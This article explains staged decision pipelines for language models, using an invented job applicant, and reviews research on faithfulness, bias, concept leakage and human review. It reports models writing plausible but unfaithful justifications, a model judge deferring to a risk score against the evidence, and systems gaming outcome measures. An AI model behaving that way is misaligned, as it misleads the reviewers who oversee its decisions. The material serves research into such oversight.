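# Staged decisions by language models: summarising, scoring, justifying and verifying before a final answer

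## What is a staged decision, and what is it for?

A staged decision is one that a language model reaches through several recorded outputs, each of which a person or another model can inspect before the decision takes effect. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of writing to continue a text with likely words, which lets it summarise documents, answer questions and grade essays. Researchers have built or proposed staged decisions for screening job applications, checking medical bills, testing factual claims and sorting manuscripts sent to journals. They hope that readers of the intermediate outputs will catch errors and bias that the answer alone would not reveal. This depends on the outputs being related to how the model reached its answer, and they may not be.

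### An invented applicant

Amina Yusuf applies for a job as a project coordinator. The company gives a language model her file and a prompt (the written instructions for the task) that asks for a one-word answer. The model returns "reject". A manager who wonders whether that was right can only check by reading the file, which is the work the company wanted to avoid.

In a staged decision, the model writes four things before it comes to a verdict, which is the final decision ("interview" or "reject"):

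1. a summary of the file, one paragraph long;
2. scores from 0 to 5 on relevant experience, technical skill, written communication and leadership;
3. a justification, which ties each score to a passage in the file;
4. a verification, in which the same model or a second one checks the earlier outputs.

Each of these is a step. Ordinary code then applies a combining rule, a fixed formula that turns the scores into a verdict. Here the rule is to add the four scores and interview anyone with 12 or more. Yusuf's total is 11, so the verdict is a rejection. Before it goes out, a reviewer, meaning a person who may stop or correct the decision, can read any of the steps.

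Suppose the company now runs the file again, changing only the name to Claire Bennett. This is a counterfactual test, which repeats a case with one irrelevant detail altered and compares the outputs. Both files contain the line "Ran a team of six".

| | Claire Bennett | Amina Yusuf |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase in the summary | "led a team" | "helped run a team" |
| Relevant experience | 4 | 4 |
| Technical skill | 3 | 3 |
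| Written communication | 2 | 2 |
| Leadership | 4 | 2 |
| Total (pass mark 12) | 13 | 11 |
| Verdict | interview | reject |

The verdicts differ, but only the steps show where the difference lies. Three scores match, the whole two-point gap is in leadership, and the summaries differ in the phrase about leadership. A reviewer can compare "helped run" with the line in the file and see within seconds that the summary understates it.

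But a single pair proves little, because language models pick their words partly at random (a setting called temperature controls how much). The same file run twice under the same name might also yield "led" once and "helped run" once. Only a gap that persists over many pairs suggests that the name made the difference. Another difficulty is that Yusuf's record looks sound on its own. The score of 2 fits the phrase "helped run", the justification cites the right entry in the file, the addition is correct, and no step mentions her name. An unstated bias is an influence on the verdict that the steps never mention. The reviewer needs the original line or the second file to find this one.

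### Context, chain of thought and model judges

Each step can be affected by anything in the model's context, which is all the text available to the model when it writes an output. If the company runs every step in one conversation, the context for the scores includes the prompt, the summary and the full file, with the name. The company could instead make a new call to the model for each step and pass on only selected text, such as the summary with the name removed. Separating the contexts this way prevents some information, such as the name, from directly affecting the scores.

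A staged decision resembles a chain of thought in that the model writes intermediate text before giving its answer. In a chain of thought, the model reasons in one continuous text and chooses what to write and in what order. The designer of a staged decision fixes the steps beforehand, so code can store the output of each step separately, reject a score outside the allowed range, or pause the process until someone has read the summary.

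In the scoring step, the model acts as a model judge, which is a language model that grades or compares texts, or rules on a claim. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), a framework for screening résumés, the judge is given the type of task, the criteria, the item to grade and a few labelled examples. It returns a judgment such as a score, an explanation of that judgment, and feedback for making the evaluation more accurate. Model judges can also grade other models' reasoning. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) used two judges from different model families to grade the explanations that fact-checking models gave for their verdicts, in order to catch correct verdicts that rest on poor reasoning. The paper also cites earlier findings that an answer's position and length can bias a model judge, so a company that uses one for its verification step adds another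 possible source of error.

### The argument for inspection

One reason to record steps is that they are easier to check than the final decision. A manager has to form her own view of the whole application to decide whether "reject" was correct, but she needs only two lines of text to decide whether "helped run a team" is a fair account of "Ran a team of six". Some steps are harder to check, such as a 3 for technical skill, which is largely a matter of opinion, but even then she is arguing about only one criterion and one passage.

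Some outcomes also never come to light, or come too late to help. If the company rejects Yusuf, it will never learn how she would have done the job. If it hires Bennett, it may need a year to find out. Ought, a research organisation that was building an AI research assistant called Elicit, generalised this point in a 2022 post that placed machine-learning systems on a spectrum. At one end are process-based systems, which people build from tasks they understand and supervise step by step. At the other are outcome-based systems, which designers tune as a whole to do well on final results. Ought preferred process-based systems for two reasons. People can still supervise them when nobody can collect outcomes in time, as with policy decisions or forecasts decades ahead. They also don't rely on a measure of success that a capable system could learn to game, for instance by corrupting the sensors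 or institutions that measure it. The second reason was about advanced AI and catastrophe, but a screening tool tuned on "employees who stayed two years" has a small version of the same problem.

One of Ought's examples is hiring. An outcome-based business adviser would learn to hire from the returns on earlier decisions. A process-based adviser would imitate choices that look good to a human supervisor before the results are known, with AI tools helping the supervisor evaluate the options thoroughly. A mixed version would imitate the human choices but use an opaque predictor of long-term results to break ties between options that look equally good. Ought expected most real systems to mix the two approaches.

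The post drew a comparison with engineering. Engineers had no record of similar telescopes to go by, but they expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan. Trusting a language model's reasoning in the same way requires dividing it into pieces worth inspecting. The name for this division comes from Ought's *Factored Cognition*, which defines it as breaking sophisticated learning and reasoning tasks into many small, mostly independent ones. A literature review on iron supplements, for example, becomes a series of questions about each study: whether it was a randomised trial or a meta-analysis of trials, whether its participants resembled the person asking, and whether the risk of bias is tolerable. A reader who distrusts the conclusion can check which studies were excluded and at which question. Ought claimed little of this as original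 and credited most of what was new to Paul Christiano and Jon Uesato. The post presents an argument but no experiments.

A staged decision is not necessarily more accurate than a single call. *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification* (Hölter, Geis and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 36 invented billing cases. In the staged version, a model assessed each billed item separately and had to quote the documentation word for word, and code worked out the result. In the single-call version, the model received the whole case and the whole fee catalogue at once. The staged version matched the expected result in 28 cases against 35 for the single call with one model, 22 against 19 with a second, 33 against 32 with a third, and 28 against 32 with a fourth. The second model also made fewer wrongful approvals when staged, 5 rather than 14. With one run per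 model on so few cases, the small differences in matched results are not evidence for either version, and the one large difference favours the single call.

The staged version did leave a record of why each bill passed or failed. The record showed that some of the model's correct judgments had no valid quotation from the file to support them. The code did not count those judgments, so the system lost some right answers. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how much the organisation values being able to check decisions, and Hölter and colleagues say that tests with human reviewers are still needed.

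### Human antecedents and AI Chains

Psychologists divided up human judgment in a similar way long before language models existed. In 1956 Daniel Kahneman, then serving in the Israeli Army, observed that interviewers' overall ratings of recruits predicted their later success poorly. He replaced those ratings with separate scores on six attributes, including sense of duty, sociability and punctuality. The simple average of the six scores predicted performance better than an intuitive judgment after an unstructured interview. An intuitive judgment made after the scoring was also useful, and combining it with the average gave the best predictions.

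Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony (2019), in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, turned that experience into a procedure for boards and investors, the Mediating Assessments Protocol. The decision makers choose a handful of attributes in advance and assess each one on the facts, independently of the others. They delay any overall judgment until they have scored every attribute, unless they find a fact that rules out the deal. The delay is meant to counter first impressions: an investor who has just watched an impressive product demonstration tends to rate the company's managers more favourably too. The protocol uses numerical scores because descriptions such as "strong" or "helped run a team" can read as praise or as doubt, depending on what the reader already thinks.

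Kahneman and his co-authors share Ought's starting point. They write that strategic decisions cannot easily be "quality checked", so an organisation has to work on the process that produces them. They advise against fixed weights and want experienced people to use their intuition at the last stage, whereas the invented employer's combining rule leaves no room for it. Dozens of studies support structured interviews, but for the wider protocol they offer the impressions of a venture capital firm whose results, they say, will take years to measure. The protocol also relies on keeping the assessments separate, which a model does not do when it writes all its scores in one context.

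*AI Chains* (Wu, Terry and Cai, 2021) is an early and influential treatment of staged decisions by language models. It defines chaining as splitting a complex task into smaller steps, each of which a separate run of the model can complete, with the output of one step serving as input to another. The idea took inspiration from crowdsourcing, where organisers divide a job among online workers, as in the text-editing workflow Find-Fix-Verify. The paper's running example turns blunt feedback on a presentation into a kind and useful review. One step lists the problems, the next suggests remedies for each, and the last writes a friendly paragraph.

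Twenty employees of a large software company tried the model with and without a chain. On a seven-point scale, they rated their control over the result at 6.2 with the chain and 4.5 without it, and the help they got in thinking through the task at 6.0 and 3.6. Two outsiders who did not know which version had produced which text preferred the chained results in 85% and 80% of comparisons. Participants also isolated individual steps to find where a bad result began, much as programmers use unit tests. This helped because an error in an early step could spoil everything after it. However, nine participants mentioned the chains' complexity and steeper learning curve, and four were unsure how a change in one place would affect the final result.

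The study is good evidence that people find steps easier to work with. It is weaker evidence that steps help people inspect decisions, because the participants did writing tasks, which had no right or wrong verdict. Participants also rated the chained version as more transparent, but a misleading record could have given them the same impression. Wu and colleagues used steps partly to compensate for a 2021 model that struggled to do several things at once. The billing results suggest that this is less necessary with newer models, one of which did almost perfectly in a single call.

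### How far published systems match the pattern

No single publication appears to define exactly these four steps, but published systems use some of them, in varying order and under different names. *AI Hiring with LLMs* (Lo, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a résumé screener close to the invented employer's. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ranks models by running them through a three-stage process. *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (Boos, 2026) proposes an as yet untested filter for journal submissions.

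| System | Recorded outputs, in order | What settles the result |
|---|---|---|
| Lo and colleagues, résumés | extracted details; scores in five categories; written feedback; formatted scores | a weighted sum of the scores |
| Lin and colleagues, factual claims | smaller claims; summary of evidence found online; justification together with verdict | the model, in the same output as the justification |
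| Boos, manuscripts | for each of four criteria, a justification and then a score from 1 to 5, from three models | a mean of at least 3.5, with no criterion averaging below 2, sends the paper to human reviewers |
| Hölter and colleagues, medical bills | quotations; missing details; explanation; verdict on each item | code, which checks the quotations and applies a fixed order of precedence |

The peer-review simulation in *LLM-REVal* (2025) also uses a pass mark, accepting papers whose scores average at least 6 out of 10. *ClaimCheck* (2025) describes a fact-checking system that summarises articles, combines the evidence and then gives a verdict with its justification. Users can download a report on each stage. The tool in *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (2026), which audits climate-policy studies, follows an order of stages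 fixed in code and leaves the judgment to a human expert at the end. Boos goes further and hides the models' scores from the human reviewers so that the scores don't sway them. Only the editor sees both the scores and the human reviews.

### The premise behind the argument

Lo and colleagues write that recruiters can trace how their system assessed a candidate and why it assigned a particular score. Their experiment compared the system's scores with those of human resources professionals, which gives evidence about accuracy but not about whether recruiters can trace a decision. Their claim about tracing, like the whole argument for inspection, assumes that the written steps produced the verdict.

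In Yusuf's case the premise is guaranteed only for the last link, because code added the scores and the total of 11 caused the rejection. If her name was in the context when the model wrote the scores, it may have directly lowered the leadership score and also led the model to write "helped run". In that case, changing the phrase to "led" and running the scoring again would leave the leadership score at 2. The model may also have been disposed to reject her from the start and written a justification to fit, which is a rationalisation.

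Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning behind the model's output. An explanation can have either quality without the other. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that she takes for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because she will act on it. She cannot detect the fault by reading carefully, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge the explanation would not need it.

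A thought experiment in the same paper shows that steps can help a reviewer without being faithful. In it, a system highlights random meaningful words in a text whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because the odd highlights would make them suspicious, but the highlights would not reflect how the model works. A false phrase in a summary is worth correcting whether or not it affected the score. But faithfulness matters when the reviewer finds no fault in a record, because such a record is evidence of a sound decision only to the extent that its steps are faithful.

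Sensible names for a system's parts do not settle the question either. Ought made this point about MuZero, a program that plays Go and chess at expert level. Its designers trained all its components together to win games, so the component that looks like a model of the world need not represent anything a person would recognise.

*Who Makes the Decision?* (2026) documents a failure in a pipeline much like the ones above, a system for spotting illicit cryptocurrency transactions. The auditors gave the system's model judge identical evidence with a risk score of either 0.10 or 0.90. The system's normal prompt instructs the judge to match its verdict to the score, and under that prompt the judge did so in nearly every case. It followed the score even when readable evidence contradicted it, so its verdict could not be taken as a reading of the evidence.

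Better models do not obviously give more useful justifications. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) reports tests of whether seven models' justifications for their answers to mathematical and factual questions help people and model judges tell right answers from wrong ones. Larger models and further training greatly improved accuracy, but the justifications became no more useful for this purpose and in some cases less useful, particularly when the answer was wrong.

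Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation will be strictly faithful, because an explanation simplifies and so loses something. They prefer a graded measure, which could show that explanations are faithful enough to use for some tasks or kinds of input but not others. For the invented company, that would mean running many files, changing one phrase in each summary, and counting how often the score changes.

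## How is the pipeline built, and what may each step see?

To change a phrase in a summary and rerun the scoring, the company needs code that can run the scoring step alone on an input it chooses. How the designers pass text from one step to the next determines whether this is possible, and also which details of a file, such as the applicant's name, can influence which outputs.

### The steps as an algorithm

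Let x be the case file, s the summary, q1 to q4 the four scores, j the justification, v the result of the verification and d the verdict. One version of the invented company's pipeline is then:

```
s   =  Summarise(x)
qk  =  Score(criterion k, s)          for k = 1, 2, 3, 4
j   =  Justify(x, s, q1, q2, q3, q4)
v   =  Verify(x, s, q1, q2, q3, q4, j)
d   =  "interview" if q1 + q2 + q3 + q4 ≥ 12, otherwise "reject"
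```

The first four lines are calls to a language model, and the last is ordinary code. The brackets list everything a call receives apart from its instructions. The scoring calls receive the summary but not the file. The justification call needs the file because it must cite passages from it. Some designs write the justification before the score.

| Step | What code stores | What a reviewer can do before the next step |
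|---|---|---|
| Summary | the text, and the version of the file it came from | compare it with the file and correct it |
| Scores | four whole numbers from 0 to 5 | question a score, or rerun the scoring with a corrected summary |
| Justification | the text, and the location of each cited passage | look up the passages |
| Verification | "pass", or a list of problems and the steps they concern | decide whether the problems are real and send the case back |
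| Verdict | the result, the total and the version of the rule | hold back the letter to the applicant |

For each call, the company has to store the full input, the model and the prompt version as well as the output. If the file contains only a leadership score of 2, nobody can tell afterwards whether the applicant's name was in the context.

In *The "10th Juror"* (2026), Miao, Wang and colleagues describe MARS-Gov, a pipeline that looks for biased wording in Dutch government documents and stores a record. For each sentence, it retrieves legal and policy texts, and a model summarises them. The summary may contain definitions, criteria, examples and caveats but no verdict, so that it doesn't decide the case in advance. Another model call lists the groups that the sentence might affect. Nine more calls, named jurors, each check the sentence for one category of bias, such as disability or religion,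 and the system adds a temporary juror for any listed group that the nine don't cover. Each juror returns a yes or no, a confidence level, a severity rating and a short rationale. A fixed rule then either clears the sentence or sends it to one more call, the Judge, for a verdict. If the Judge finds bias, the system drafts a minimal rewrite and runs the detection steps on it.

The stored trace contains the evidence and its sources, the list of groups, every juror's report, the rule's action, the Judge's verdict and rationale, the rewrite and the result of the final check. Someone who disagrees with a verdict can see whether the system retrieved the wrong law or a juror misread the sentence. If a juror's report is missing or unreadable, the rule sends the sentence to the Judge, so a technical failure cannot be mistaken for a clean result. The algorithm does not pause for human review, but Miao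 and colleagues recommend using it only where qualified experts review what it proposes.

### Three ways to arrange the contexts

The simplest pipeline is a single call that asks the model to fill in headed fields such as "Summary", "Scores" and "Justification". When the model writes Yusuf's leadership score, its context includes her file, with her name, and the summary it has just written. Her name can lower the score directly or through the summary's phrase "helped run". The company receives all the fields at once, so a reviewer can correct the summary only after the model has written the scores.

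In a multi-turn conversation, the company asks for the summary first and the scores later, so a reviewer can correct the summary in between. But the file is still in the context, and the name can influence the scores as easily as it could in the single call. The phrase "helped run" also stays in the context beside the reviewer's correction, unless code edits the conversation.

The company could tell the model to ignore the name, but this may not work well. *IDEA* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) changed one factor in a case, held the others constant, and measured how far the model's answer moved with and without an instruction to disregard that factor. Across three sizes of the Qwen-3 model and three ways of obtaining an answer, the instruction reduced the factor's influence by between 6% and 43%. These figures may not hold for hiring or for stronger models, because the cases were everyday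 questions about common sense, planning and time, and the largest model had 32 billion parameters, but they do show that an instruction is a much weaker safeguard than removing the text.

With separate contexts, the scoring call can receive only the summary, without the name. The name can still affect the scores indirectly, because the call that wrote the summary received it. If the name led the model to write "helped run", the scoring call will mark Yusuf down for leadership. To prevent this, code has to remove the name before the summary step. Other details can stand in for a name, such as a pronoun or membership of a Somali students' association, and some of them may be relevant to the job.

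The verification step, by contrast, needs both the summary and the original file. Like a human reviewer, it can find the error in the summary only by comparing it with the original line. Code can still remove the name from the file before this step sees it.

*Leveraging Language Models to Discover Evidence-Based Actions for OSS Sustainability* (Khan and Filkov, 2026) extracts practical recommendations for open-source software projects from 829 research papers, using a different input for each stage. The first call receives a paper and returns candidate recommendations. The second receives the paper and one candidate, checks whether the paper explicitly mentions it, and looks for the stated impact and evidence. The third receives only the recommendation and definitions of "sound" and "precise", and classifies the recommendation. Mixtral-8x7B handles all three calls, but each call starts afresh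 and does not indicate where the candidate came from, so the model has no earlier answer in its context to stay consistent with.

The second stage discarded 101 of 2,023 candidates because it did not find them in the papers. Two people then checked a sample of 100 recommendations, and their agreed labels matched the model's in 87% to 98% of cases, depending on the label. They labelled impact, evidence, soundness and precision, but not whether a recommendation appeared in the paper, so their check does not test the 101 rejections. Khan and Filkov also report no comparison with a pipeline that told the model it was checking its own work, so the benefit of hiding this is unmeasured. They acknowledge that the model's general tendencies remain, so if it mistakes a certain phrasing for clear advice in one stage, it will probably do so in the others.

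In the third stage, the call receives only a sentence of advice, so it can judge whether the advice is clear and free of contradictions but not whether it works. Khan and Filkov define soundness accordingly.

### A rule or an overall judgment

When code combines the scores by a set rule, the verdict is guaranteed to follow from them, and anyone can repeat the calculation. But the code can't check whether the scores themselves are right, such as whether Yusuf deserved the 2 for leadership.

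IDEA, the framework that He and colleagues propose, has a more elaborate rule. The model first suggests yes-or-no factors for a type of decision, such as whether a loan applicant has stable employment or a good credit history. The researchers then describe up to 256 combinations of these factors to the model and ask how likely approval would be in each. The model answers on a seven-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". A fitting procedure estimates what probability each phrase stands for and how much weight each factor has. The resulting formula is:

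P(approve) = σ(α + Σ βj fj + Σ γij fi fj)

Here fj is 1 if factor j is present and 0 if it isn't, βj is the weight of that factor, and α is a baseline. The last sum runs over pairs of factors, and γij is an extra weight that applies only when factors i and j are both present. The function σ turns the total into a probability. For a new applicant, the model only fills in the factors, and code calculates the result. If the file doesn't show whether a factor is present, the model generates 50 plausible completions and code averages the probabilities.

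Removing the weights for pairs lowered the largest model's average accuracy over five datasets from 78.6% to 71.0%. The invented company's rule has no such weights, so two extra points for technical skill count the same whether or not the applicant can communicate. The rule also allows excellence on one criterion to make up for a serious weakness on another.

A user who wants to exclude credit history can set its weight, and the weights of all pairs that include it, to zero. In He and colleagues' example, this raises an applicant's chance of approval from 21.6% to 52.3%. The zero weights guarantee that credit history has no influence within the formula. But the model still reads the whole file when it fills in the other factors. A poor credit history could make it less likely to mark employment as stable, which would indirectly lower the chance of approval.

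He and colleagues also examined 50 wrong answers per dataset to find where the errors began. With the smallest model, 58% of errors came from filling in the factors and 27% from the formula. With the largest, the shares were 32% and 43%, and the rest came from averaging over unsettled factors. In one case, an executive had rejected a proposal without looking at its data, but the small model marked "thorough evaluation" as present, so the formula worked correctly on a false input.

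A rule also leaves out any factor its designers did not include. In one loan case, the applicant had been the bank's customer for 15 years, but IDEA had no factor for this. IDEA estimated a 67% chance of approval, and the true outcome was approval. When three credit analysts independently listed the relevant factors, they named nine. The model's list of seven included six of these but missed the applicant's relationship with the bank, regional economic conditions and the quality of guarantors.

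The alternative is to let a model read the scores and the file and write the verdict itself. Suppose Yusuf built the scheduling software that the company uses. No criterion covers this, but a model can take it into account. It can also reject an applicant with four good scores. Or it may add nothing to the scores, like the model judge in the cryptocurrency pipeline, which followed the risk score regardless of the evidence. *ForeSci* (2026), a test of AI agents' judgment about future research, documents a related failure called "evidence-to-decision drift". An agent's answer can be traceable to its sources and still treat a symptom as a cause, recommend the wrong kind of action, or aim at the wrong time horizon or level of detail.

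MARS-Gov combines the two approaches. Its fixed rule clears about 65% of sentences, and the Judge decides the rest. The Judge receives the sentence, the evidence and the jurors' reports but not the rule's action, so the rule's thresholds don't influence its reasoning. It also receives each juror's yes or no, so it could still just follow the majority. An employer could do something similar by computing the total, asking a model for a separate verdict, and sending every disagreement to a reviewer.

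### When the same count means different things

Some rules treat different cases the same way. Suppose the company has a model read each of an applicant's references in a separate call and report whether the reference describes good leadership. Code then credits the applicant with leadership if at least two references do. An applicant with two such references out of three gets the same credit as one with two out of six, although four of the second applicant's referees did not describe good leadership.

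Wu works out the size of this error in *Split the Labor* (2026) and calls it count-scale drift. Say that one applicant in five is a good leader, and that the model reports leadership in 90% of references for good leaders and 20% of references for others. The calculation uses log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false, because independent pieces of evidence then simply add up. If k of n references mention leadership, the log-odds that the applicant is a good leader are:

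log(0.2/0.8) + k · log(0.9/0.2) + (n − k) · log(0.1/0.8)
= −1.39 + 1.50k − 2.08(n − k)

Each mention adds 1.50 to the log-odds and each silence subtracts 2.08. Two mentions in three references give about −0.46, or a probability of 39%, while two in six give about −6.7, or roughly 0.1%. Requiring two mentions therefore sets a much lower threshold for an applicant with six references than for one with three, and each extra reference lowers it by another 2.08. The threshold falls faster with a more accurate reader, because that reader's silence is stronger evidence.

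The calculation assumes that the references are independent and that silence is informative. If a referee never saw the applicant lead anyone, that reference's silence isn't evidence, and the drift disappears. The sum of Yusuf's four scores also avoids this problem because every applicant receives the same number of scores. Where the number of sources varies, Wu's remedy is to add up the log-odds and set the pass mark on the resulting probability.

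Wu found the fault in the combining rule of a working system that identifies the reasons behind the outcomes of past cases. A separate call reads each source and returns a conclusion, a reliability class, a rationale and a reference to the source. The reliability class depends on the source's length and on whether the model gave a grounded rationale, because models' own statements of confidence are poorly calibrated. Code gives each source a weight of 0, 0.3 or 1 and accepts a reason when its weights add up to 1. The weights are hand-set guesses, and cases have between one and 25 sources. Such a rule provably drifts under the stated assumptions, but the number of wrong results it has caused is unknown, because Wu has not yet tested whether the system makes more false claims on cases with more sources, or put the remedy into use.

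### What a score can carry besides its label

In Yusuf's case, a score labelled "leadership" may also reflect her name. Research on concept bottleneck models, which must make their predictions through named concepts, has studied a similar effect called leakage. For example, one neural network might take a photograph of a bird as input and output probabilities for "black wings" and "medium-sized", and another would then predict the species from those probabilities. The concepts are supposed to explain the prediction, much as the scores are supposed to explain the verdict.

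Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) that such numbers can contain much more information than their names suggest. They trained one network to estimate whether a picture of a handwritten digit showed a 4, and whether it showed a 5. A second network had to classify the digit as odd or even from these two estimates alone. The pictures contained no 4s or 5s, and half the digits were odd. Since the true answer to both of the first network's questions was always "no", the second network should have been right about half the time, but it was right 69% of the time. Nobody had trained the first network to distinguish odd digits from even ones. Its estimates varied slightly with how closely each picture resembled a 4 or a 5, and these variations held enough information about the digit's shape to help the second network classify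 it.

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the information about the outcome that is in the estimates but not in their yes-or-no versions. In the digit experiment, rounding every estimate to "no" would have removed this leakage. But rounding doesn't always remove all leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could together reveal more about the pictures than expected.

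Leakage gets worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. In another of their experiments, the outcome depended on whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the model had named concepts for only two of them. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. An ordinary network that received the correct yes-or-no answers for the two concepts reached 0.875. The bottleneck model, with both parts trained together, reached 0.999 because the values labelled as the first and second concepts also carried information about the third number. A company that tuned its scoring prompts to predict who stays in the job could cause similar leakage, with the scores coming to reflect information that its four criteria omit.

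Some leakage may be worth keeping. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) points out that real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model limited to the listed concepts will lose accuracy. On this view, leakage is acceptable as long as the model still responds properly when a person corrects a concept. The argument is persuasive for identifying birds but weaker for hiring, where information that improves a prediction may be what the employer has promised to ignore.

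Espinosa Zarlenga also counts bypasses as a form of leakage. A bypass carries information from the input to the final predictor without going through the concepts. A verdict step that receives the file as well as the scores has the same structure, as does the Judge in MARS-Gov, which reads the original sentence. The verdict may then appear to be based on the scores when they had little effect on it.

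In these experiments, one neural network passed finely graded numbers to a second, which learned to exploit them. A fixed sum of whole-number scores leaves less room for this. But four scores from 0 to 5 still allow 1,296 combinations, and changing just one score is enough to produce the gap between Bennett and Yusuf. A reviewer can see from a score's label which question the model had to answer, but other things may have influenced the answer.

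### Calls, delay and lost facts

Separate steps take more calls and more time. Miao and colleagues report these averages for MARS-Gov with Gemini 2.5 Pro, next to a plain request to the same model for a verdict:

| Arrangement | Calls per sentence | Seconds per sentence | Dollars per 1,000 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.85 |
| MARS-Gov | 12.4 | 19.2 | 7.35 |
| MARS-Gov without the rule that clears sentences early | 28.6 | 41.5 | 18.30 |

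An employer with a few hundred applicants could easily wait for the calls to finish, but a service that has to answer at once might not be able to. Pausing for a reviewer would add far more delay than the calls do.

MARS-Gov did get better results in return for its cost. Miao and colleagues compared the full pipeline with a single call that gave the model the same evidence and all the tasks. The F1 score, which combines the share of flagged sentences that are truly biased with the share of biased sentences that are flagged, was 0.812 for the single call and 0.880 for the pipeline. The share of neutral sentences wrongly flagged fell from 6.7% to 2.5%. The pipeline added nine specialist jurors as well as separate contexts, so the improvement may have come from the extra readings rather than the separation.

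Facts can also disappear between steps. If the summary leaves out a budget that Yusuf managed, a scoring call that receives only the summary can't count it in her favour. Similarly, when the sources are divided among several calls, no call can detect that documents in different calls contradict each other or only make sense together. Wu compared separate readings with a single prompt that contained every source. The reasons named in the separate readings were more often correct (82% against 65%), but those readings found fewer of the correct reasons (46% against 61%). Wu doesn't treat these differences as established because the comparison covered only 33 cases.

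Wu's system restores some of the missing context by giving each call the sources that came just before and summaries of older ones, but the readings are then no longer independent. A mistake in an early summary can recur in several later readings, and the combining rule will count it as agreement between sources. Wu recommends separate readings where the number and reliability of sources vary, where the organisation must show which source supports each conclusion, and where a wrong answer is worse than none. Wu considers a single prompt better for a few similar sources that don't conflict.

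## Do reviewers catch more errors when they can see the steps?

Organisations pay for separate calls and stored outputs partly so that somebody can read the steps. How much this helps depends on the reader. Developers, who study many finished cases to find the weak part of a pipeline, have used recorded steps to make large improvements. Results are more mixed for reviewers, who must accept or reject a single decision, and explanations have sometimes made them more willing to accept wrong advice. Monitors, which are models that read another model's steps and flag problems, seem to do better with the reasoning than with answers alone, though there is less evidence for this.

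### Developers tracing a fault

*Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers at Ought repaired pipelines. They ran a pipeline on cases with known answers, traced each wrong answer to the step where it began, changed that step and measured again. In one task, which came from Ought's research assistant, Elicit, the pipeline had to determine from the report of a medical trial whether the trial used a placebo (a dummy treatment) and, if so, what it was.

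In the first version, a ranking program picked the paragraph that seemed most relevant, and a language model answered from that paragraph alone. It correctly identified whether there was a placebo for 71% of 48 test papers, and it described the placebo correctly for 25% of 20.

All 14 wrong yes-or-no answers were about trials that did have a placebo. The selected paragraphs showed why the pipeline missed the placebo. In every case, the ranking program failed to pick the passage that mentioned it most clearly. In ten of the 14, the chosen text contained no evidence of a placebo, so a better answering step would have made no difference. In the other four, the text mentioned the placebo without fully describing it, and the model failed to infer that the trial had one.

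Reppert and colleagues replaced the selection step with two methods. The first identified the groups of participants in the trial and asked whether any group had received a placebo. The second asked the question about each paragraph separately and combined the answers. Accuracy rose to 98%. The new records showed that almost all of the gain came from the second method, which could not be seen from the accuracy figure alone. Whenever the first method found a likely placebo group, it also concluded that participants might have known which group they were in, so it answered "unclear".

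To improve the descriptions, the researchers gave the model several relevant paragraphs instead of one. They then moved on to two more tasks, reporting how well participants had kept to their treatment and answering questions about research papers on language processing.

| Task | Test items | First version | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25% | 65% |
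| How well did participants keep to the treatment? | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Questions about language-processing papers | 100 | 38% | 69% |

In the treatment task, 80% of the first version's errors were false claims that the paper did not mention the information. All 51 of these errors began in the selection step. When the researchers supplied the right paragraphs, accuracy rose only to 77%, so the answering step also needed work. They improved it by adding examples of good answers to the prompt. The same methods then worked on the language-processing papers, so they were not specific to medical trials.

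These figures are now mostly of historical interest, because the model dates from 2022 and the changes mainly helped it use long documents better. A simple search for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" scored 94% on the yes-or-no placebo question, but only 10% on the descriptions. The study had no comparison group of developers working without the records, so the gains measure the effect of the whole procedure, not of the visible steps alone.

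The developers also had the correct answers throughout. The invented company could use the same procedure to improve its summaries, because it can check what a file contains, but it has no correct answer to check against when deciding whether Amina Yusuf should get an interview.

### People who must accept or reject advice

Without an answer key, a reviewer has to judge from the explanation whether the advice is sound. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested how well people do this. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks, which were judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the American law school admission test. They chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person, 84% on the reviews and 65% on the logic questions. If the AI had been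 far more accurate, people would have done best by accepting all its answers, so an explanation that only made them accept more answers would have looked helpful.

Some participants saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted phrases that supported the recommended answer. For logic questions, it was an argument of one or two sentences. The researchers took the arguments for correct answers from a test-preparation book and wrote similar ones for wrong answers.

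Explanations did not significantly change overall accuracy on any task. On the beer reviews, for example, participants scored 89% without explanations and 88% with them. But on the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the recommended answer helped people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. The arguments for the logic questions are the closest equivalent to the justification in a staged decision, and somebody could write a convincing argument for any answer.

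For the book reviews, by contrast, explanations improved accuracy by 5% on the cases the AI got wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot those mistakes on their own and so learned to rely less on the AI. Unlike a manager who screens applicants, participants found out after every answer whether they had been right.

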